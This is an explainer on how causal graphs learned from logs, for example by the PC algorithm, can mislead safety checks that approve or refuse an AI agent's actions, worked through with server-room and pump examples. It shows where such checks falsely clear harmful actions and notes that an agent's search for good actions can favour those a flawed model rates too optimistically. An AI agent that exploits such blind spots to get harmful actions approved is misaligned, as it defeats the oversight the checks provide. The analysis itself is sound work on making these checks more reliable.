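# When learned causal graphs mislead safety checks on an agent

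## Causal graphs and the safety checks built on them

An AI agent is a program that acts on a system by itself, doing things such as restarting services, changing settings, or moving work from one machine to another. The damage from such actions is often indirect, occurring a step or two away from what the agent touched. Some designers therefore add a safety check that allows or refuses each proposed action before the agent carries it out. One family of checks uses a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly cause which. From the graph, the check can work out whether an action can affect something dangerous, and in which direction.

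A safety check's verdict depends on the causal graph it uses. People rarely know an agent's entire environment, so the graph is often learned from data, and it can be wrong if the data is limited. The check may then pass a harmful action even though all its calculations are correct. Ordinary statistical error can cause this without an attacker.

### A server room as a causal model

For example, an agent might run a server room described by four variables: the computing load, the reading of a temperature sensor on the processors, the power of the cooling plant, and the air temperature. A higher load heats the processors and raises the sensor reading. A controller responds by increasing the cooling power, which lowers the air temperature. The load also heats the air directly. The causal graph is therefore load → sensor → cooling → temperature, with a separate arrow load → temperature. The air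 temperature is the hazard variable, which must stay within safe limits.

The sensor sits on the processors because, if it hung in the room, its reading would depend on the air temperature and the arrows would form a loop. A basic causal graph has no loops, which is why it is called a directed acyclic graph (DAG).

A structural causal model adds to the graph one equation for each variable, which gives the variable's value from its direct causes and noise. With all quantities measured as deviations from their normal level, the server room has these equations:

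- load = N₁
- sensor = load + N₂
- cooling = sensor + N₃
- temperature = 2 × load − 0.5 × cooling + N₄

The four N terms are independent random noise with variance 1. The equations have the same form as a small example by Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *How PC-based Methods Err*, but with a weaker cooling plant. The graph shows only the inputs to each equation, not the numbers, so an arrow allows a direct effect of any strength, including zero. As Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) point out in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a causal graph's assumptions lie in its missing arrows, each of which rules out a direct effect.

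An intervention, written do(cooling = c), sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. The equation cooling = c replaces the usual equation for cooling, and the other equations stay the same. If the agent lowers the cooling by one unit, the temperature rises by half a degree.

In the room's logs, however, more cooling goes with a slightly warmer room, because cooling runs hard when the load is high and a high load heats the room. The covariance of cooling and temperature is 2 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 and the variance of cooling is 3, so a regression of temperature on cooling has a slope of about +0.17. Anyone who took that slope for a causal effect would expect the room to get cooler when the agent turns the cooling down.

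Load is a confounder here because it is a common cause of cooling and temperature. If nobody had recorded it, it would be a hidden common cause. Sensor and cooling are mediators between load and temperature because load affects temperature partly through them. One unit of load directly raises the temperature by 2 degrees and indirectly lowers it by 0.5 through the cooling, for a total effect of +1.5 degrees. Temperature is a collider on the path load → temperature ← cooling because both arrows point to it.

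Confounders and mediators transmit association until the analyst holds them fixed, whereas a collider blocks association until it is held fixed. Among hours with the same sensor reading, for example, load and cooling are unrelated, because the remaining variation in cooling is noise. But if the analyst keeps only those hours in which the room was also equally warm, high load tends to go with strong cooling, because otherwise the room would have been warmer. The selection creates this association without any causal influence to account for it.

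The general rule is d-separation. A set of variables blocks a path if it contains a variable on the path that is not a collider there, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither that collider nor anything downstream of it. A set d-separates two variables when it blocks every path between them. The server room has just two such cases. The sensor d-separates load from cooling, and load and cooling together d-separate the sensor from temperature.

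*Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) sets out two assumptions that connect d-separation to data. Under the Markov condition, every d-separation in the graph appears in the data as an independence. Under faithfulness, the converse holds, so every independence in the data comes from a d-separation in the graph and none from influences that cancel out. Causal discovery, which infers a causal graph from data, commonly relies on both assumptions. It looks for a graph that could have produced the independences in the data.

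The graph also shows how to get a causal effect out of a log. An adjustment set is a group of variables that the analyst holds fixed so that an association equals a causal effect. The direct causes of the variable that the agent sets always form such a set for any variable that is not among them, provided the graph is right and has no hidden common causes, as Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, recall. For the cooling plant the only direct cause is the sensor reading, s, and the distribution of the temperature t after an intervention is

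p(t | do(c)) = Σₛ p(t | c, s) p(s).

The adjustment compares temperatures at different cooling levels among hours with the same sensor reading, then averages the results over the readings, weighting each by how often it occurs. A regression that includes the sensor reading finds the true effect of −0.5. Holding the load fixed would also work.

### Three kinds of check

A *path check* needs only the graph, the variable that the action sets and the hazard variable. It allows the action if no chain of arrows leads from the action's variable to the hazard variable, and otherwise refuses it or passes it to a person. In the server room, it refuses every action on load, sensor or cooling. It even stops the agent from turning the cooling up, because it ignores the size and sign of effects.

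Practical systems soften it. GuardedAct, a system by Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, vets repairs that a language model proposes for software made of many small services. It lists the services within three dependency steps of the one the action touches. For each of them it multiplies the service's traffic weight by the share of a simulated period in which the service runs badly, and it adds up the products. The sum is the action's blast radius B, which enters the score

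1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − r),

where B_max is the largest blast radius among the candidate actions and r, between 0 and 1, measures how easily one can undo an action of this type. GuardedAct executes an action by itself at a score of 0.6 or more and calls a human below that. In 500 trials the repairs damaged 5.2% of the previously healthy services, against 25.6% when the language model acted directly, and 35% of actions went to people. The graph here is a map of which services depend on which, and the calculation takes the map to be complete.

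An *effect check* needs more inputs: the graph, the action, the hazard variable, logged data, a tolerance and a confidence level. It uses the graph to choose an adjustment set, estimates the effect of the action on the hazard variable, and computes a confidence bound on the dangerous side. It allows the action if the bound is within the tolerance. Suppose the agent wants to lower the cooling by one unit, the tolerance is a rise of 0.3 degrees, and the log holds 1,200 independent records. With the sensor held fixed, the estimate will be near +0.5 degrees and the 95% upper bound near 0.58, so the check blocks the action. *CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) describes a gate of this kind. In a worked example, the gate lets an agent add a database index because the lower bound on the time saved, 2.85 milliseconds, is above zero.

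A *simulation check* starts from the system's current state, sets the action's variable to its new value, and computes the other variables step by step up to some horizon. It uses one fitted equation per variable, with the inputs that the graph prescribes. It refuses the action if the predicted value crosses the limit at any step; Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, builds a planner on this rule. The intermediate steps can matter. Suppose each arrow in the server room graph takes one time step, and the agent holds the load two units above normal. The temperature rises by 4 degrees and stays there for two steps, until the cooling catches up and brings the rise down to 3. If the limit is a rise of 3.5 degrees, a simulation check refuses the action, but an effect check that compares only the eventual rise with the limit would allow it.

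### How errors in the graph become errors in the verdict

A check can go wrong in two ways. A false clearance is a harmful action that the check allows, and a false refusal is a harmless action that it blocks. Four kinds of graph error lead to them, with different tendencies in the three checks:

| Error in the graph | Path check | Effect check | Simulation check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing arrow | False clearance | Either; false clearance if a lost confounder masks the harm | False clearance if the lost effect was harmful, false refusal if it was protective |
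| Surplus arrow | False refusal | No bias by itself; either, when hidden common causes are present | Little by itself, given enough data; either, when hidden common causes are present |
| Reversed arrow | Either | Either | Either |
| Omitted common cause | None directly; false refusal if a surplus arrow takes its place | Either, depending on signs | Either, depending on signs |

**A missing arrow.** If cooling → temperature is missing from the graph, the path check finds no route from the cooling plant to the hazard and lets the agent switch the plant off. Some missing arrows don't change the verdict. Without load → temperature, for example, the load still reaches the temperature through sensor and cooling. But a missing arrow can only remove paths, so any error it causes in a path check is a false clearance. The same is true of a graded score, though the error is harder to see. In GuardedAct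 a restart has r = 0.10, and by the formula above it runs without a human if its blast radius is at most 44% of the largest one. A missing dependency can leave a busy service out of the sum and bring a restart within that limit. Cai and colleagues concede that the dependency graph may be incomplete where services change quickly.

A different missing edge, sensor → cooling, misleads the effect check. Without it, the cooling plant has no causes in the graph, so the check adjusts for nothing and uses the raw slope of +0.17. It predicts that one unit less cooling will make the room 0.17 degrees *cooler*, with an upper bound of about −0.11 on the temperature change, and allows the action. A longer log only narrows the interval around the wrong number. The missing edge that misled the path check, cooling → temperature, may not affect the effect check, which still adjusts for the sensor and finds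 −0.5 unless its designer has set it to report zero whenever the graph has no path.

In a simulation check, a missing arrow removes a channel of influence. Without load → temperature, the check doesn't predict the 4-degree rise and approves the extra load. Without sensor → cooling, the simulated plant never responds to the load, so the predicted rise stays at 4 degrees instead of settling at 3, which errs on the side of caution. As an example of the extreme case, in which no influence spreads at all, Madapathi ran a planner that predicts no change whatever the action. The planner broke the safety limit in 27% to 39% of episodes, depending on the environment.

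Extra arrows in a causal graph can only add paths, so the only errors they cause in a path check are unnecessary refusals. For example, a mistaken arrow from the room's lights to its temperature stops the agent from switching off the lights. This is a good reason to prefer a graph with too many arrows for a path check.

The preference carries over to the effect check, up to a point. Peters and Bühlmann proved that if the learned graph contains every true arrow and some extra ones, adjustment still gives the right effect, and the extra variables change only the precision of the estimate. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) shows that holding fixed a further cause of the outcome makes the estimate more precise, while holding fixed a variable that influences only the treatment may make it less precise, which widens the interval and leads to more refusals.

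However, the proof assumes that there are no hidden common causes. For example, the server room data might also include a count of maintenance tickets. Compressor wear lowers the cooling power and produces tickets, and blocked vents raise the temperature and produce tickets, but nobody records wear or blockage. The tickets influence neither cooling nor temperature, but they correlate with cooling because of the wear, so a discovery method may well draw an arrow from tickets to cooling.

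With that arrow in the graph, tickets count as a direct cause of cooling and enter the adjustment set. But the ticket count is a collider between wear and blockage. Among hours with the same number of tickets, more wear means less blockage, so weak cooling goes with open vents and a cooler room, and looks harmless. Suppose wear lowers the cooling one for one, blockage raises the temperature one for one, wear and blockage each have variance 1, and the ticket count is their sum. The estimated harm of one unit less cooling then falls from 0.5 degrees to 0.17. With 1,200 records the upper bound is about 0.24, which is within the tolerance of 0.3, so the check allows an action whose true effect is 0.5. Cinelli and colleagues use this structure as their first example of a "bad control", and remark that traditional econometrics textbooks would recommend controlling for the variable. The same surplus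 arrow therefore makes a path check needlessly refuse an action on the tickets and makes an effect check allow a harmful cut in the cooling.

Reversing an arrow removes one arrow and adds another, so it can cause the errors of both a missing arrow and an extra one. Peters and Bühlmann compare two faulty versions of a five-variable graph. The version with an extra arrow still gives all 20 effects correctly, but the version with a single reversed arrow can give 8 of them incorrectly.

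If the learned graph of the server room reverses the edge sensor → cooling, it no longer has a path from sensor to temperature. A path check then allows a recalibration that makes the sensor read one degree low, although this actually reduces the cooling and warms the room by half a degree. An effect check also fails on this proposal. It holds load and cooling fixed because they are the direct causes of the sensor reading in the faulty graph. Cooling is actually the mediator of the harm, so holding it fixed makes the estimated effect zero. The effect check is also wrong about the cooling plant itself, which again has no causes in the graph, so the check gives the same misleading +0.17 as before.

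The simulation check shares only some of these failures. It also misses the recalibration, because the simulated cooling no longer depends on the sensor. But it correctly predicts what happens when the agent turns down the cooling, because the equation for temperature still has the correct inputs.

**An omitted common cause.** Suppose hot weather raises both cooling power and room temperature one for one, the weather has variance 1, and the log doesn't record it. With the sensor held fixed, the estimated effect of cooling moves from −0.5 to exactly zero, so an effect check would allow turning the plant down. If the omitted cause moves cooling power and temperature in opposite directions, the check becomes too strict. For example, if the plant runs harder on cheap electricity at night, when the outside air is also cooler, cooling looks more powerful than it is and the check blocks harmless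 reductions. A simulation check fits its temperature equation to the same log, so it has the same kind of bias.

A path check does not use effect sizes, so a common cause missing from the graph does not affect it by itself. The check can go wrong if a discovery method draws an arrow to account for the correlation which that cause produces. Faltenbacher and colleagues note that no directed arrow between two variables can represent a common cause that is absent from the graph. If the arrow runs from the action's variable towards the hazard, the check produces a false refusal.

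False clearances may also be more common in use than in a random sample of actions, because an agent searches for good actions, and this search can favour those whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for learned models of an environment in general. For example, a cost-minimising agent would pick a cooling cut that saves electricity and seems to leave the room cool.

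### Where the graphs come from

Logs are the easiest data to get, since most systems already keep them. What a method can learn from them depends on its assumptions and the sample size. Experiments are better for determining which way an arrow points, but they are costly and often unavailable, as *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) observes. In a server room, for example, the direct way to find out what happens without cooling is to switch it off, which the safety check is meant to prevent.

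Experts can draw a causal graph from what they know, but they sometimes confuse correlation with causation. *DoWhy* (2021) describes perhaps the hardest case as one where even the experts do not understand the system well enough. Translating knowledge into a graph also involves judgement. In *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), two coders who translated the same statements into graphs produced exactly the same graph only 51% of the time.

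Language models can draw the graph in place of an expert. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) took every ordered pair of variables in six published graphs and asked 12 models whether the first directly causes the second. The models drew far too many arrows. They wrongly accepted 40% of the pairs with only an indirect influence and 36% of the pairs whose published arrow runs the other way, against 28% of the other unconnected pairs. On the largest graph, with 186 variables, fewer than 2% of the arrows they drew were in the published graph, and they missed about half of the published arrows. A path check on such a graph would refuse nearly everything. The models were all open-weight and had at most 72 billion parameters, so stronger systems may do better, but on the largest graph the larger models did no better than the smaller ones.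 *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference* (2026) describes models failing sharply rather than gradually once a graph exceeds what they can handle.

Drawing causal graphs by hand soon becomes impractical, mainly because of their size. Four variables allow 543 different acyclic graphs, and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. Even judging one ordered pair at a time means answering n(n − 1) questions for n variables, which is 12 for the server room and 34,410 for the graph with 186 variables. The test application for GuardedAct ran on 30 service instances, which makes 870 ordered pairs, not counting the settings and loads within each instance. In a live system, the services also change while someone is drawing the graph.

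## How a graph is learned from samples, and how one wrong test spreads

The best-known way to learn a causal graph from logs is the PC algorithm, which Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published in 1991. PC runs many tests of whether two variables are independent when certain others are held fixed, and it builds the graph from the results, without estimating causal effects. Several other methods begin with the same steps, including the FCI algorithm, which allows for hidden common causes.

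### The PC algorithm step by step

Colombo and Maathuis (2012), in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*, divide the PC algorithm into three steps. The first determines which variables to join. PC starts from a complete graph, with an undirected edge between every pair of variables, and deletes the edge between any two that look independent. It tests for independence in rounds, holding no variables fixed in the first round, one in the next, then two, and so on. To save time, it holds fixed only variables that still have an edge to one of the pair. Whenever it deletes an edge, it records the variables it was holding fixed as the pair's separating set.

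The server room graph starts with six edges. If every test gives the right answer, PC keeps all six in the first round. In the second round, load and cooling test as independent given the sensor reading, so PC removes the edge between them. In the third, sensor and temperature test as independent given load and cooling, so PC removes that edge too. The four remaining edges form a ring: load – sensor – cooling – temperature – load.

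In the second step, PC looks for colliders. It takes every group A – B – C in which A and C share no edge, and checks whether B is in their separating set. If it is not, A and C are independent without holding B fixed, which can happen only if B is a collider, so PC draws A → B ← C. In the server room, the separating set of load and cooling contains only the sensor. Temperature also lies between them but is not in the set, so PC draws load → temperature ← cooling. The ring has no other colliders.

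The third step directs more edges. If the graph contains A → B – C, and A and C have no edge between them, PC draws B → C, because the opposite arrow would make B a collider and the second step has ruled that out. Other rules prevent loops. None of these rules applies in the server room, so the two edges in load – sensor – cooling stay undirected. Independences alone cannot determine their directions, but both arrows into the hazard variable are correct.

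PC provably finds every edge and every direction that can be inferred from independences if faithfulness holds, there are no hidden common causes, and every independence test is correct. A log is only a sample, so tests run on it can be wrong.

### What an independence test can detect

If all relationships are linear and the noise is Gaussian, two variables are independent given a set S exactly when their partial correlation given S is zero. Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008), in *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm*, use the standard test for this, which goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher. Its statistic is

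√(n − |S| − 3) · |atanh(r)|,

where n is the number of records, |S| is the number of variables held fixed, and r is the partial correlation in the sample. For small correlations atanh(r) is almost equal to r. At the 5% significance level, PC keeps the edge if the statistic exceeds 1.96 and deletes it otherwise.

With 1,000 records and nothing held fixed, PC treats any sample correlation below 0.062 as zero. By the same formula, detecting a true correlation of 0.3 in 80% of samples takes about 85 records, a correlation of 0.1 takes about 780, and a correlation of 0.02 takes about 19,600. Halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number of records needed.

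In the server room, the weakest of the six raw correlations is 0.15, between cooling and temperature, because the load partly masks the effect of the cooling. A check on the cooling plant needs the edge between these two variables more than any other, but with 100 records the test detects the correlation only about a third of the time. In the other samples, PC deletes the edge in the first round and never tests that pair again, although the correlation is stronger (−0.28) with the sensor held fixed.

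Each additional variable held fixed makes the test weaker. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, describe the loss of power as sharp for most tests. By Fisher's formula, the loss is small when records are plentiful, since holding ten variables fixed weakens the test only as much as removing ten records. The loss is much larger for categorical variables, because ten on/off variables have 1,024 combinations and a log of 1,000 records has about one record for each.

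No test works for every kind of data. Averin and colleagues cite a theorem by Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters showing that, for continuous variables, a test that limits false alarms under every possible form of conditional independence has no power to detect any dependence. A usable test therefore has to assume something about the data. Fisher's test, for example, assumes linearity and Gaussian noise.

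If a test reports a dependence that does not exist, PC keeps a surplus edge. If it misses a real dependence, PC deletes a true edge or records the wrong separating set, which can also give edges the wrong direction. Malinsky (2024), in *A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection*, objects that PC deletes edges by "accepting the null", treating a failure to find a dependence as proof that there is none. He notes that it is fairly easy to keep surplus edges below 10% in simulations, but hard to avoid losing true ones. The error that is harder to avoid is also the worse one for a path check, because missing arrows cause its false clearances.

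### A weak chain that looks like a collider

Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Incoherency Scores for Constraint-based Causal Discovery Algorithms*, an earlier version of *How PC-based Methods Err*, give an example with only three variables. In terms of a cooling system, a pump setting X affects the coolant flow Y, which affects the pipe pressure Z:

- X = N₁
- Y = 0.2 × X + N₂
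- Z = 0.2 × Y + N₃

The noise terms are independent with variance 1. Pump and flow have a correlation of about 0.20, as do flow and pressure. The correlation between pump and pressure is only about 0.039, because the influence passes through two weak links.

With 1,000 records, the test practically always detects the two direct links. It detects the dependence between pump and pressure only about 24% of the time. In those samples PC usually goes on to find that the two are independent given the flow, and returns the correct chain without directions. In the other 76% it deletes the edge between pump and pressure in the first round, with an empty separating set. The flow is not in that set, so PC draws

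pump → flow ← pressure.

According to this graph, changing the flow cannot affect the pressure, so a path check allows any change to the flow. In reality, raising the flow by 10 units raises the pressure by 2, which is twice the standard deviation of the pressure's own noise. An effect check also fails, because the graph lists pressure as a cause of flow, which makes the calculated effect of flow on pressure zero. In a simulation check, the pressure never responds to anything the agent does.

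The test missed only a tiny dependence, but the error reverses a different arrow, from flow to pressure. That arrow's effect is five times as large, and the correlation between flow and pressure is obvious in the same data.

More data solves the problem in this case. The detection rate reaches 80% at about 5,100 records and 97% at 10,000. Faltenbacher and colleagues report in their appendix that most of their simulations with these coefficients ended in the collider graph, but they do not break this down by sample size, which ranged from 50 to 10,000. By Fisher's formula, most runs should end in that graph at 1,000 records but not at 10,000. At 50 or 100 records, PC usually also removes at least one of the direct links.

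A looser significance level helps less. Kalisch and Bühlmann proved that PC finds the right edges with a probability approaching 1 as the log grows, provided that the smallest nonzero partial correlation does not shrink too fast. Their proof uses a significance level that depends on that correlation, which nobody knows in practice. For the pump data with 1,000 records, the level would be about 54%, so the test would give a false positive in more than half of the cases where no dependence exists. The next section examines λ-strong faithfulness, an assumption that also requires a minimum size for every real dependence.

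### How the error reaches other arrows

PC uses each test result to decide what to test and draw next, so a wrong result can affect parts of the graph that have little to do with the two variables tested. Faltenbacher and colleagues describe edge directions that become untrustworthy "far away from the error source".

An extension of the pump example makes this concrete. Suppose a thermostat controls the pump, and the flow affects both the pressure and the vibration of the pipe:

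thermostat → pump → flow → pressure, and flow → vibration.

The first two links have a coefficient of 1 and the last two have a coefficient of 0.1, again with unit noise. Pressure and vibration are correlated because they share a cause, but the correlation is only 0.029. With 3,000 records, the test misses this correlation about 64% of the time, but it almost never misses the other dependences.

If PC misses the correlation of 0.029 between pressure and vibration and the remaining tests are right, it still finds the correct four edges. But it treats the flow as a collider and draws pressure → flow ← vibration. In the third step, PC must not create another collider at the flow, so it draws flow → pump. It then draws pump → thermostat to avoid a collider at the pump. The one missed correlation has reversed all four arrows. A path check on this graph finds that neither the thermostat nor the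 pump affects the flow or the pressure, so it lets the agent set the thermostat and pump to any value.

Wrongly deleting one edge can also leave a false edge elsewhere. In a five-variable example by Colombo and Maathuis, PC wrongly deletes the edge X₃ – X₄. The true graph also has no edge X₂ – X₄, but to remove that edge PC must test X₂ and X₄ while holding X₁ and X₃ fixed. Because X₃ no longer counts as a neighbour of X₄, PC never runs that test and the false edge stays. If PC runs the test before deleting X₃ – X₄, it removes the false edge, so the learned graph depends on the order in which the variables are listed. Colombo and Maathuis fix this with PC-stable, a variant that updates the lists of neighbours only at the end of each round. In the example, PC-stable removes the false edge but still loses X₃ – X₄.

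The order of the variables can matter a great deal when there are many variables and few records. Colombo and Maathuis ran the original algorithm on the activity of 5,361 yeast genes in 63 samples, using 25 random orderings of the genes. Each run produced about 5,000 edges. Only about 1,500 of these appeared in every run, and about 2,000 appeared in at most half of the runs. They then used the graphs to rank causal effects between genes and compared the rankings with experiments that had switched genes off. Some orderings produced much better rankings than an earlier published analysis, and others produced rankings indistinguishable from guessing.

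### Conflicting arrows and the rules that hide them

Wrong tests can sometimes be detected because the test results require PC to draw the same edge in both directions. Faltenbacher and colleagues give an example with variables X₁ to X₆ in a row, where PC has found colliders at X₃ and X₆. The collider at X₃ forces the edges between X₃ and X₆ to point right, but the collider at X₆ forces them to point left. No acyclic graph with these edges has exactly those two colliders, so at least one test must be wrong.

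A wrong test can also affect arrows outside the contested edges, so marking only those edges is not enough. PC also draws X₃ → X₂ → X₁ because it found a collider at X₃. Nothing contradicts those arrows, but if that collider is a mistake, they have no basis either. Faltenbacher and colleagues conclude that a conflict anywhere in the graph casts doubt on directions that look undisputed.

Much software removes the conflict without reporting it. In the version of the pcalg package that Colombo and Maathuis describe, a later collider overwrites the arrows of an earlier one. Faltenbacher and colleagues say that the causal-learn package also keeps the last orientation.

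In the server room, such a rule can decide whether the check works at all. Suppose an unlucky sample makes sensor and temperature look independent in the first round, and every other test is right. (With 100 records, a test misses this particular correlation, 0.37, about 4% of the time.) PC still finds the correct ring of four edges, but the separating set of sensor and temperature is now empty. Besides the true collider at temperature, PC therefore sees a collider at cooling and another at load:

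- load → temperature ← cooling
- sensor → cooling ← temperature
- sensor → load ← temperature

The edges between temperature and its two real causes now have arrows in both directions. If the software processes the true collider last, load and cooling point to temperature, and a path check blocks the action of switching off the cooling plant. If it processes the true collider first, the other two colliders overwrite it, no arrow leads to temperature, and the check allows every action. The check's result depends on the order of the columns in the log, and the finished graph shows no sign of a conflict.

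Another rule prioritizes the independences with the highest p-values. Faltenbacher and colleagues consider this only a heuristic, because every p-value is equally likely when two variables really are independent. A high p-value therefore doesn't show that the result is especially reliable.

Other versions of PC leave an edge's direction undecided when it is in doubt. PC-p, from *Estimating and Controlling the False Discovery Rate for the PC Algorithm* (2016), removes the directions from conflicting colliders and derives no further arrows from them. *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference* (Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang, 2006) introduced Conservative PC, which runs extra tests before it accepts a collider. It looks for every separating set among the neighbours of the two outer variables, and labels the group of three ambiguous if the middle variable is in some of these sets but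 not others.

Conservative PC would usually catch the error in the three-variable pump example, even though that error causes no conflict. Plain PC stops testing pump and pressure once they look independent. Conservative PC would also test them with the flow held fixed and would nearly always find them independent again. Only one of the two separating sets would then contain the flow, so the edge's direction would stay undecided, and a cautious path check could treat the edge as a possible route to the pressure. However, Colombo and Maathuis found that conservative PC can label nearly all such groups ambiguous in real samples. Very few directions may then be decided, and a cautious check would refuse most actions.

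### Other ways to choose a graph

Score-based methods compare whole graphs instead of testing one pair at a time. A common score, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), measures how well a graph fits the data and subtracts (log n)/2 for every parameter, where n is the number of records. For the pump data, the chain and the collider have equally many parameters, so the one that fits better scores higher. With 1,000 records, the chain fits better in about 73% of samples, whereas PC avoids the collider in only 24%. The wrong graph still scores higher about a quarter of the time, and the method selects the higher-scoring graph even when the difference is negligible. In an early comparison by Kalisch and Bühlmann, methods based on this score found many of the true edges but also many false ones, while 91% of the edges that PC found were real.

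Neural methods mostly build on NOTEARS, a 2018 method that expresses the ban on loops as a smooth equation, so that gradient descent can fit all the arrows together. They replace its linear equations with neural networks. As *Quantum-enhanced causal discovery for a small number of samples* (2025) points out, PC makes no assumption about the form of the causal relationships, whereas NOTEARS does. (PC's independence tests may still need one.)

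Recent work on PC tries to limit one kind of error at a time. *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) extends conservative PC and proves a bound on the expected share of false discoveries, counting both false colliders and surplus edges. For linear Gaussian data without hidden common causes, and under a very weak form of faithfulness, the bound is (Δ + 1) × α + p, where Δ is the largest number of neighbours of any variable, α is the significance level, and p is the chance that a preliminary step misses a connection. With four neighbours, α = 0.05 and p = 0.01, the bound is 26%. It does not cover missed edges. Jahn and colleagues justify this on the grounds that false causal claims can do more harm than missed ones. That may be true in science, but it is usually false for a path check.

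Malinsky's proposal guards against missed edges by reversing the test, so that PC deletes an edge only when the data show that the correlation is smaller than a chosen tolerance. Keeping edges by default suits a path check, but small tolerances need a lot of data. With 1,000 records and Fisher's statistic at the 5% level, PC cannot delete any edge if the tolerance is below about 0.052. The correlation between pump and pressure is 0.039, so a tolerance strict enough to keep that edge would leave the graph complete, and a cautious path check would reject every action. With a tolerance of 0.039, a single test needs about 5,600 records to rule out a truly absent dependence in 80% of samples.

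## Near-violations of faithfulness: causes whose effects almost cancel

The link between the pump and the pressure was hard to detect because the pump barely influenced the pressure. A strong influence can also produce a tiny correlation if the cause acts along two paths whose effects nearly cancel. Exact cancellation violates faithfulness.

### A cooling plant that hides the load

In the server room as described so far, the direct heating from the load outweighs the cooling that the load triggers through the sensor and the plant. Suppose the operators now install a plant with four times the effect:

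- load = N₁
- sensor = load + N₂
- cooling = sensor + N₃
- temperature = 2 × load − 2 × cooling + N₄

With the coefficients that Faltenbacher and colleagues use, each unit of load adds 2 degrees directly and removes 2 degrees through the plant. Substituting the equations into one another gives temperature = −2N₂ − 2N₃ + N₄, which doesn't contain the load. Load and temperature are therefore independent, even though a strong arrow joins them.

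PC deletes the edge between them in the first round. Every other test gives the right answer, so PC also removes the edges load – cooling and sensor – temperature, and ends with an undirected chain. If someone then directs the edges by time, the learned graph is

load → sensor → cooling → temperature.

While the controller is running, the total effect of load on temperature is zero, and an effect check on the load gives the correct result. The learned graph becomes misleading when something holds the cooling power constant, for example when a technician locks the plant for maintenance or the plant reaches its maximum. The graph's only path from load to temperature runs through cooling, so a path check that takes the fixed cooling into account allows any load. But each unit of load now heats the room by 2 degrees, so three extra units heat it by 6.

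A simulation check makes the same mistake, and it is also wrong when the controller is running. It fits temperature to cooling alone, which gives a slope of −1.33, so it predicts that an extra unit of load will *cool* the room by 1.33 degrees and that a one-unit cut in cooling will warm it by 1.33 degrees, when the true warming is 2 degrees.

The missing arrow is easy to find in the same data. With cooling held fixed, load and temperature have a partial correlation of 0.85, which Fisher's test usually detects with a dozen records. PC never runs that test because it has already deleted the edge. Conservative PC does not run it either, because it re-examines only pairs that share a neighbour, and load and temperature share none in the chain.

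If the log does not include the sensor, the result is worse. PC finds that load and temperature are independent when cooling is not held fixed, so it treats cooling as a collider and draws load → cooling ← temperature. This graph has no directed path from cooling to temperature, so a path check lets the agent switch the plant off.

When effects almost cancel, they can leave a real dependence that is too small to distinguish from zero in the available sample. This is a near-violation of faithfulness. If the direct coefficient is 2.05 instead of 2, for example, the correlation between load and temperature is 0.017. Every dependence in the graph now appears in the distribution, so faithfulness holds, and PC would find the right edges with unlimited data. But with 1,000 records the test detects this correlation only about 8% of the time, hardly more than its 5% rate of false alarms. Detecting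 it 80% of the time takes about 28,000 records.

Score-based methods have a similar problem. One false graph has the arrows load → cooling ← temperature and load → sensor ← cooling. It has as many arrows as the true graph and implies that load and temperature are independent, which is almost correct. With a direct coefficient of 2.05 and 1,000 records, the true graph scores higher than this one in only about 54% of samples. No arrow in the false graph leads to temperature, so a path check would allow every action.

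### Why regulated systems cancel

The standard defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation is extremely unlikely. The direct effect of load has to exactly offset the product of the coefficients along the other path. The combinations of coefficients that meet this condition form a surface with no volume (a set of measure zero), so coefficients drawn at random from a continuous range would practically never meet it.

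Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, objects that real systems do not get their coefficients by random draw. Rational numbers also have measure zero among the real numbers, yet people use them constantly, because nobody picks numbers at random from the number line. Some systems survive, and attract scientific interest, because their causal influences balance.

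Andersen's main example is a group of sea slugs that live in estuaries, where salinity changes with the tides and seasons. The slugs can seal themselves off from the water, and two ion pumps in their muscle cells together keep the internal salt balance steady. External salinity affects the cells in several ways, but the internal salt balance is independent of it over the range in which the slugs live. Slugs with badly matched pumps would have died, so evolution favours the coefficients that the standard defence treats as infinitely unlikely.

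A cooling system goes through a similar selection. Its operators adjust the controller until peaks in the load no longer show up in the temperature. The better they succeed, the weaker the correlation that PC needs to find the arrow from load to temperature. If new processors produce more heat, the operators adjust the controller again, so one coefficient changes to compensate for another. Such compensation in regulated systems also weakens another defence of faithfulness, that a cancellation is unstable and disappears when a coefficient changes slightly.

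Real controllers are never perfect, but they can mislead a discovery method even if faithfulness strictly holds. Andersen notes that an apparent violation caused by the limits of measurement misleads the method just as much as a genuine one. Telling the two apart would require already knowing the causal graph.

*When Dependence Disappears* describes how a dependence can fade without finely balanced coefficients. In many nonlinear systems, the effect of one variable on another depends on the state of the system and can even change sign. In the paper's toy example, a predator population suppresses prey growth in one ecological phase and is associated with the opposite effect in another. Similarly, opening the outside vents in a server room might cool the air in winter and heat it in summer, and over a year the two effects could average out to almost nothing.

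Adding the season to the log solves the problem with the vents. A test for nonlinear dependence might also detect that the temperature varies more when the vents are wide open. The paper mainly addresses harder cases, in which the state has many dimensions and is only partly observable. In those cases, including earlier values of the recorded variables recovers only some of the missing information.

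### No sample size is enough for every case

With a direct coefficient of 2.05, about 28,000 records are usually enough to detect the correlation. With 2.005, the number is about 2.8 million, because the correlation is a tenth as large. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003) proved in *Uniform consistency in causal inference* that the number of records needed has no upper limit.

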